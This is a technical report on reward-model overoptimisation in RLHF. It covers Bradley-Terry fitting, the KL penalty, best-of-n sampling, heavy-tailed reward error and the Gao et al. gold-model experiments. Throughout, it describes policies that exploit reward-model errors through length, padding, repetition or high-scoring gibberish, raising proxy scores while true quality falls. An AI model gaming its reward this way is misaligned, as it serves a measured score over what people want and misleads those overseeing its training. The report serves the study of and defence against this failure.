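# Heavy-tailed reward models in RLHF: how proxy and true reward diverge, and what the tails imply for alignment

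## Reward models, their errors, and what heavy-tailed means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People can't grade every answer the model produces during training, so developers first train a separate reward model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) traces the method from early work on summarisation through InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, to Meta's Llama 2.

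The reward model only approximates what people want, so training against it is subject to Goodhart's law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) quotes the law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the extreme case, called overoptimisation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) and much other work, further gains in the reward model's score make the answers worse. How far training can safely go depends on the reward model's errors, especially their tail, meaning how often the model scores an answer far above its worth.

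### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the whole procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. They began with a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. For each post they gathered several candidate summaries, showed them to labellers in pairs and asked which was better, collecting 64,832 comparisons in total. They trained a reward model on these choices and then used reinforcement learning to move the language model towards summaries with high scores. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size with supervised training alone, the figure was 43%.

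Turning choices into scores takes some assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a latent score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

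Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers replace $r$ with the model's output $U(x,y)$ and adjust its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(U(x,y_w) - U(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by a linear layer that outputs one number. Nothing in that layer bounds the number, which is why Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, objects to theories that assume bounded rewards.

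The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the reference summaries to zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the average score of the model before optimisation to zero.

The formula also flattens out at large gaps, which matters more for the tail. The higher-scored response has a 99.3% chance of winning at a gap of 5 and a 99.995% chance at a gap of 10, so telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 20 would take a very large number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues express this using Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation reveals about a parameter. The information from each comparison includes a factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.00005 at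 a gap of 10. Preference data therefore constrain extreme scores much more loosely than ordinary ones, even when annotators choose exactly as the model assumes.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and error

The learned score $U$ is the proxy reward. The true objective, whatever people would want on full reflection, is the gold reward $V$. The reward error $X$ is the difference between them, so that

$$U = V + X$$

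Outside the laboratory nobody observes $V$, so nobody observes $X$ either. Gao and colleagues got round this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers, and could then compute both scores for any answer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training a small model to imitate a large one simulates training a large model to imitate people. In experiments of this type, "gold reward" means the large model's score, which has errors of its own.

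Some of the error comes from limited data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are more than $10^{225}$ possible strings of 48 tokens, roughly the maximum summary length in the Reddit study. The reward model has to extrapolate to nearly all of them from about 65,000 comparisons.

Annotators also introduce errors. In the same study, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on only 73%. Noise of this sort averages out as data accumulate, but systematic bias does not. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project whose labellers had a different idea of quality from the researchers. The resulting model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly and the researchers rated fairly low. In the notation above, the latent score $r$ behind the labellers' choices differed from $V$, so a reward model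 that fit those choices perfectly would have reproduced the difference. Annotators also differ in expertise, attention and values, but the basic Bradley-Terry model uses a single score for all of them.

The remaining source of error is training the language model, which changes the answers the reward model has to score. A reward model that predicts held-out comparisons well may still be wrong about text unlike anything in its dataset, and optimisation moves the language model towards such text if it scores well. Liu and colleagues list repetition, padding and exaggerated style as familiar symptoms.

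Selection makes these errors dangerous. An answer can reach a high $U$ through a high $V$ or a high $X$, and an optimiser given only $U$ cannot distinguish the two. An error that averages zero over ordinary answers can therefore be large and positive over the answers that optimisation makes more likely. Negative errors do less harm because they only make underrated answers rarer, so the discussion of tails concerns the upper tail.

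### The KL penalty and the policy it produces

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning a language model is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability for each answer given the prompt. The base policy $\pi_0$ is the model before optimisation. The usual safeguard against reward error is a charge for moving away from it, and the usual measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

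$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of new to old probabilities. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the new policy assigns zero probability to answers that made up half of the base policy's probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

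The KL divergence averages the log probability ratio over the new policy's own answers, so a huge increase in a rare answer's probability adds little if the answer stays rare. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from one in ten billion to one in ten thousand. This millionfold increase contributes $10^{-4} \times \log 10^6$, or about 0.0014 nats. The KL penalty can therefore fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed. The chi-squared and Rényi divergences penalize such jumps more.

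With a penalty weight $\beta > 0$, training aims to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[U(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Stiennon and colleagues implemented this by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from the score of each sampled summary and optimising the result with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its text close to the kind on which the reward model was trained. Other work fixes a KL budget in advance, and $\beta$ is then the multiplier that enforces it.

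The penalised problem has an exact solution whenever the quantity $Z$ below is finite:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{U(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{U(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

This follows from rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

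Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. With $\beta = 1$, if one answer scores 3 points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 20. If it scores 30 points above, the factor is about $10^{13}$. Lowering $\beta$ makes these factors larger. PPO only approximates the tilted policy, but most of the theory is about $\pi^*$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to the two-stage procedure, uses the formula in reverse. It computes a reward from the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

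### Best-of-n

The reward model can also improve answers with no further training of the language model. In best-of-n sampling the base policy writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Larger $n$ means stronger optimisation of the proxy. Researchers like the method because it is simple and because its distance from the base policy has a formula:

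$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this gives $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84 nats. For $n = 1{,}000$ it gives 5.9 nats, and for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest run by Gao and colleagues, it gives about 10.

The derivation ranks each answer by the fraction $u$ of the base policy's answers that score below it. Assuming no ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The highest of $n$ independent draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density under the density itself gives the formula. The density never exceeds $n$, so best-of-n never makes any answer more than $n$ times as likely as before. Mroueh proves that under weaker conditions the formula is an upper bound, with equality when no two answers share a score and the scores vary continuously. The formula can overstate the change when the base policy nearly always gives the same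 answer, because drawing 16 copies and keeping one changes almost nothing.

The KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ policy and the base policy depends only on $n$, but the gain in reward also depends on the distribution of the base policy's scores. If the scores are Gaussian, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 1.92 for exponential tilting at the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, best-of-16 raises the average by 2.38 standard deviations. Mroueh stresses that the tail of the reward under the base policy limits such gains, and that a better alignment algorithm cannot raise this limit.

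### Light and heavy tails

The tail function of a random quantity $X$ is the probability that it exceeds a given level, $\bar F(x) = \Pr(X > x)$. Every tail function falls towards zero, and what matters is how fast. The benchmark is the exponential distribution. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, define $X$ as heavy-tailed if

$$\limsup_{x \to \infty} \; e^{tx}\, \bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

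In other words, the tail decays more slowly than any exponential. All other distributions are light-tailed. Equivalently, $X$ is heavy-tailed if and only if its moment generating function $\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}]$ is infinite for every $t > 0$. One direction follows because $\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}] \ge e^{tx}\bar F(x)$ for every $x$, so the expectation is infinite if the right-hand side grows without limit.

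Nair and colleagues note that a person is much more likely to meet someone with ten times the average income than someone ten times the average height. The table quantifies this difference for four standard distributions. The unit is the standard deviation for the Gaussian and the mean for the others.

| Distribution | Tail function | Chance of exceeding 10 units | Chance of exceeding 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
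| Gaussian (light) | roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$ | 8 in $10^{24}$ | 3 in $10^{89}$ |
| Exponential (light) | $e^{-x}$ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| Weibull with exponent ½ (heavy) | $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ | 1 in 88 | 1 in 560 |
| Power law with exponent 2 (heavy) | $x^{-2}$ for $x \ge 1$ | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,600 |

Among a thousand draws from the power law, two or three will probably exceed ten times the mean, whereas a Gaussian will in practice never produce a comparably extreme draw. Doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 units divides the probability of exceeding it by 4 for the power law, by 22,000 for the exponential and by more than $10^{65}$ for the Gaussian.

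The Weibull distribution in the table yields more extreme values than the power law at both thresholds, even though its tail is lighter in the limit. The power law overtakes it only beyond about 37 times the mean. Because heaviness describes the tail in the limit, a sample of moderate size can easily rank two distributions in the wrong order.

The Weibull family also gives a scale for how heavy a tail is. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a quantity sub-Weibull with parameter $\theta$ if its tail is no heavier than $e^{-x^\theta}$, up to constants. A $\theta$ of 2 means Gaussian-like tails, 1 means exponential-like tails, and anything below 1 allows heavy tails. Power laws are too heavy for any $\theta$. Some writers reserve "heavy-tailed" for power laws or for distributions with infinite variance.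 This report's definition is wider and includes the Weibull distribution in the table, whose mean, variance and higher moments are all finite.

The exponential benchmark suits RLHF because the normalising constant $Z$ of the tilted policy is the moment generating function of the proxy reward under the base policy, evaluated at $t = 1/\beta$. The definition of tilting in *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (2024) therefore requires this function to be finite at that point.

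Whether $Z$ is finite depends on the tail of $U$. If $U$ is Gaussian with variance $s^2$, $Z$ is finite for every $\beta$, and tilting only raises the mean by $s^2/\beta$. If $U$ is exponential with mean 1, the tilted scores are also exponential, with mean $\beta/(\beta - 1)$. This mean is 2 at $\beta = 2$ and 11 at $\beta = 1.1$. When $\beta \le 1$, $Z$ is infinite and the problem has no solution. If $U$ is heavy-tailed, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so the problem has no solution however large the penalty weight is.

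### The tail depends on who writes the answers

A reward model assigns a number to each text, so whether its error is heavy-tailed depends on the policy that generates the texts. Suppose a reward model wrongly adds one point per hundred words. If the probability that the base policy writes more than a given number of words falls exponentially with that number, the error has an exponential tail, which is light. If the base policy occasionally rambles, so that its lengths follow a power law, the same reward model has heavy-tailed error. Similarly, a string of gibberish with an extremely high score affects the tail only in proportion to the probability that the base policy writes it.

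Kwa and colleagues saw some dependence of this kind in Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. They first used it to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, with ambiguous results. One diagnostic plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, while another test was consistent with a light tail. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, the scores looked approximately normal. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama result because nobody would start RLHF from a policy that generates random tokens.

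A language model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum, every moment generating function is finite, and strictly speaking no reward model is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed when it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. Because the scores are bounded, the tilted policy always exists, but when the maximum is very high, a few extreme answers can dominate $Z$, and the policy puts most of its probability on them.

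## How true reward first rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised

Measuring overoptimisation takes many judgements of true quality, because the effect is small at first and researchers have to track it across a whole training run. Gao and colleagues could collect enough judgements in 2022 because their judge was itself a reward model. They found that this judge's score, the gold reward, rises at first, peaks and then falls, while proxy reward keeps climbing. Their paper appeared at ICML in 2023, and most later work on the subject starts from its curves.

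### The gold-model experiments

The setting copied InstructGPT. The prompts were varied natural-language instructions, and the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of this policy's answers. The answer with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no annotator noise. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained each proxy on the other 90,000.

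They then optimised against each proxy in two ways, best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with both models. In nearly all the PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, letting the policy drift from its starting point.

One of their examples shows the effect on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small proxy of 12 million parameters. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 answers, the top one was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of -0.34. Of 30,000, the top one was about a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

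Both of the fitted curves measure distance by the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$. Let $G(d)$ be the average gold reward at distance $d$, with the base policy at zero. For best-of-n the curve is

$$G(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$G(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ controls the initial rise in true reward and $b$ the later decline. Gao and colleagues found the shapes of these curves by trial rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right close to the base policy. They kept it because the alternatives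 with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

By calculus, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to the base level at $e$ times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL. Later surveys sometimes confuse the two curves. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the quadratic form as the law for reinforcement learning, which would bring the gold reward down much sooner after its peak than the original curve does.

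### What changed the curve and what did not

Larger reward models raised the gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size, and only $b$ shrank as the proxy grew. Since $b$ appears in the exponent of the peak's location, a modest reduction in $b$ moves the peak much further out. Training on more comparisons also raised the gold scores, but the coefficients didn't follow as clean a trend.

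The larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy than the smaller one. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes, and both models were far weaker than current ones.

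KL grows very differently under the two optimisation methods. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In PPO each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO's gold reward therefore peaked and then fell at much larger KL values. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked far more alike, with PPO reaching a somewhat higher peak. They conclude that KL can measure the amount of optimisation within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods. A policy can reach a large KL through changes in wording that affect neither reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

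The KL penalty is standard practice, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy of the same size with several penalty weights. At any given KL, the runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than the run without one. The penalty only made the policy stop moving earlier, so it had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping. They warn that this could depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also discourages large moves away from its own recent policy, which slows the drift indirectly. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they had no explanation for the difference.

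Early stopping still helps if developers know when to stop. In the experiments, the researchers could use the gold model to find where true reward peaked, but a developer relying on human judges sees mostly the proxy score, which keeps rising after that peak.

They also used the formula to estimate what happens if developers collect fresh preferences and retrain the reward model along the way. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and suppose the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Each round contributes $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, and the total is

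$$d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

Retraining for $k$ rounds adds $b\,d \log k$, so each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes later experiments that broadly agree with this. Repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains from each further round.

These experiments leave out the gap between human labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation.

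### The same pattern without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same problem arises in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate proxy to exploit. They also tested IPO and SLiC, two related methods that fit the policy to the same comparisons with different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of method and model size. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

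For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew. With a small $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the data and then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data confirm the hump but don't show which of these two formulas is right. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge. Length may explain some of the overoptimisation, since DPO tends to produce longer and longer answers. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for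 length to the training objective, the curve changed, but the models still overoptimised.

They attribute this to the comparisons, which leave the policy badly underdetermined. In their toy case, a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset contains two comparisons, one in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and one in which $y_2$ beats $y_1$. If the base policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between their new probabilities and is lowest when these are equal. A policy that gives each of them 50% minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each the same tiny probability and puts nearly everything on $y_3$, which nobody judged. With real prompts, unjudged answers vastly outnumber judged ones, so the reward implicit in a DPO policy can be as wrong about unfamiliar text as a separate reward model.

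The pattern also appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from checking answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses language models that reason before they rate an answer. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings are on different scales, so only their directions can be compared. The paper cautions that the divergence does not identify a mechanism or establish that people would judge the quality to have declined.

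### Why gains grow like the square root of KL

The rising part of the curve has a good theoretical explanation, and it rests on one inequality. For any function $f$ of the answer for which the right-hand side is finite,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

To prove it, let $\nu$ be the base policy reweighted by $e^f$. Writing out the definition of KL gives

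$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^f\big]$$

and the left-hand side can't be negative. This entropy inequality limits how much any average can change when the policy moves a given distance. The limit depends on the exponential moments of $f$ under the base policy, and this is how the tail gets in.

Now take any reward $R$, proxy or gold, with mean $\mu$ under the base policy. Call it sub-Gaussian with variance factor $\sigma^2$ if

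$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R - \mu)}\big] \le \frac{t^2 \sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t$$

A Gaussian reward with variance $\sigma^2$ satisfies this with equality, and its tails are the heaviest that the condition allows. Following the short proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set $f = t(R - \mu)$ for some $t > 0$ and divide by $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

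This holds for every positive $t$, so one may choose the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/\sigma$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mu \;\le\; \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a policy can raise its mean reward by at most 1.4 points at a KL divergence of 1 nat, 2.8 at 4 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats. Doubling the gain requires four times the KL. For Gaussian rewards, exponential tilting reaches this limit exactly, raising the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats.

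The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so, as Mroueh points out, a better algorithm can't raise the upper bound. The square-root trends that experimenters had seen in proxy rewards therefore don't need an explanation specific to PPO or best-of-n.

A heavier tail does raise the ceiling. Mroueh treats rewards with sub-gamma tails, which lie between Gaussian and exponential ones. The bound then gains an extra term,

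$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mu \;\le\; \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}} + c\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $c$ is larger the more the tail resembles an exponential. For an exponential reward with mean 1, both $\sigma^2$ and $c$ equal 1, and the ceiling at 10 nats is 14.5. Tilting actually achieves a gain of 12.6, nearly three times the Gaussian figure. Mroueh presents such tails as a way to get more out of alignment. That is right if the tail belongs to the gold reward. If it belongs to the error, the same extra gain is worthless.

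The argument also works with $-R$ in place of $R$, so a sub-Gaussian gold reward can't fall by more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, however bad the proxy is. A KL limit therefore caps the damage, but the cap is loose. At 10 nats, it still allows a fall of about $4.5\sigma$.

Kwa and colleagues prove a more general but less precise version as their Theorem 2. If a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, bounding the KL divergence bounds its average under the new policy, and the gain over the base policy's average goes to zero as the KL does. Their proof uses exponential tilting, but the entropy inequality gives the same result. Fixing any $t$ at which the moment generating function is finite bounds the gain, and letting $t$ shrink more slowly than the KL makes the bound go to zero. For the reward error, this means that a policy very close to the base policy can't have a much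 higher average error. People who use a KL penalty rely on something like this guarantee, which no longer holds when the errors are heavy-tailed.

### From proxy reward to gold reward when the error is bounded

A ceiling on the proxy gain is no help if the whole gain consists of error. Since $V = U - X$, the gold gain is the proxy gain minus the increase in average error:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V] = \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X]\big)$$

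Mroueh considers the case in which the error is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, for any answer. The last bracket is then at most $2\varepsilon$ times the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. For best-of-n this distance is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} - \left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

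or 0.78 for $n = 16$ and 0.99 for $n = 1{,}000$. It never exceeds 1, so the error costs at most $2\varepsilon$ however many answers the proxy chooses from. The proxy's ceiling therefore carries over to the gold reward with an allowance of $2\varepsilon$. If the upper tail of the proxy reward is also at least as heavy as a Gaussian's, the proxy gain keeps growing with $\sqrt{\log n}$, and the gold gain grows with it.

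If the proxy reward differs from the gold reward by at most $\varepsilon$, the gold reward can still fall, but by no more than $2\varepsilon$ from its peak as long as the proxy reward is not falling.

The bound $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst error on any text, including text unlike anything in the training data. In the gold-model experiments, the gap between proxy and gold reward widened as optimisation went on, and $\varepsilon$ must be at least half of the widest gap. If a reward model's output has no built-in limit, there is little reason to expect $\varepsilon$ to be small enough to be useful.

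### Independent errors waste part of the budget

Suppose instead that the error is unbounded but independent of quality under the base policy, so that an answer's gold reward gives no information about the proxy's error on it. This assumption is very favourable.

Because $U = V + X$, the factor by which exponential tilting reweights each answer splits in two:

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \cdot e^{X/\beta}$$

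Let $p(v)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of $V$ and $X$ under the base policy. Independence means that their joint density is the product $p(v)\,q(x)$. After tilting it is

$$\frac{p(v)\, e^{v/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{V/\beta}]} \cdot \frac{q(x)\, e^{x/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]}$$

which is again a product. The first factor is exactly what tilting by the gold reward alone would give. At a given $\beta$, the policy ends up with the same gold reward as if the reward model had been perfect. The error only raises the bill, since the KL of the whole policy is the KL spent on $V$ plus the KL spent on $X$, and the second part buys nothing.

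Weakening the penalty can't lower gold reward in this setting either. As $1/\beta$ increases, the average of $V$ under the tilted policy changes at a rate equal to its variance under that policy, which is never negative.

The gold reward lost to reward-model error is easy to compute when both are Gaussian. Let the gold reward $V$ and the error $X$ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting raises each mean by $1/\beta$ and adds $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats of KL for each, or $1/\beta^2$ in total. At a KL of 10 nats, $1/\beta$ is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, so the proxy reward rises by 6.3 and the gold reward by 3.2. A perfect reward model would raise the gold reward by 4.5 for the same KL. Half the KL comes from raising the error, but the gain in gold reward is only 29% smaller because gains grow with the square root of the KL.

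With a noisier proxy, less of the KL goes towards improving quality. If the error has variance 9, only a tenth does, and the gain in gold reward at 10 nats is 1.4. That gain still grows as the square root of KL and never falls.

Kwa and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to derive their Theorem 4. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit, and $U$ has a continuous distribution, then the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The formal statement omits independence, but the heading above it and the later discussion make clear that the result needs it.

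The theorem also requires a stronger condition than light tails in the sense used here. The factorisation requires $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{V/\beta}]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]$ to be finite, and taking $\beta$ to zero requires this for every $\beta > 0$. Gaussian tails satisfy this condition, but exponential tails do not, even though they are light. If the error is exponential with mean 1, the penalised problem has no solution when $\beta \le 1$, so the limit as $\beta \to 0$ is undefined.

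Suppose the gold reward is still Gaussian with variance 1, but the error is exponential with mean 1 and so also has variance 1. As $\beta$ falls towards 1, the gold gain, $1/\beta$, approaches 1 and the average error goes to infinity. Fixing a KL budget instead of the penalty doesn't help, because nearly all of any additional budget goes to the error. The table compares this case with the Gaussian ones. In every row, $V$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and independent of $X$.

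| Reward error | Proxy gain at 10 nats | Gold gain at 10 nats | KL spent on quality | Gold gain as KL grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 nats | unlimited |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 5 nats | unlimited |
| Gaussian, variance 9 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 1 nat | unlimited |
| Exponential, variance 1 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 nats | approaches 1 |

The two errors with variance 1 would be hard to tell apart by their average size on ordinary answers, yet at 10 nats one leaves more than three times as much gold reward as the other. With the exponential error, the gold reward levels off at a low value but doesn't decline.

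### The fall remains unexplained

In the Gaussian model, gold reward is linear in $d$, with slope $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $V$ and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $X$. This accounts well for the $a\,d$ term in the best-of-n formula and for why gold reward climbs more slowly than proxy reward from the beginning, but nothing in the model corresponds to the $-b\,d^2$ term.

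Gao and colleagues noticed this themselves. They proved that with independent Gaussian error the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(u - \mathbb{E}[U]\big)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. The same holds approximately if the error has a small bound and only $V$ is Gaussian. Since their measured curves turned down, they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or something other than noise was at work. Their own guess was the latter. A proxy might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, which is true for the lengths it has seen, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

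True reward shows the same decline under best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy. PPO may stray from the ideal tilted policy, but that can't fully explain the decline.

Mroueh derives an upper bound that eventually falls: the gold gain is at most a square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL divergence. The second term comes from assuming that the proxy's overestimate of quality grows at least in proportion to that divergence. Independent Gaussian errors don't satisfy this assumption with any fixed constant as $\beta$ goes to zero, because the overestimate grows only as $1/\beta$ while the divergence grows as $1/\beta^2$. The bound describes how the error would have to behave for gold reward to decline, but not why real errors would behave that way.

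Wang and colleagues also overstate the case when they call the decline "a structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective. The Gaussian proxy in the example above is imperfect, because half of its variance is noise, but optimising it harder always improves the answers.

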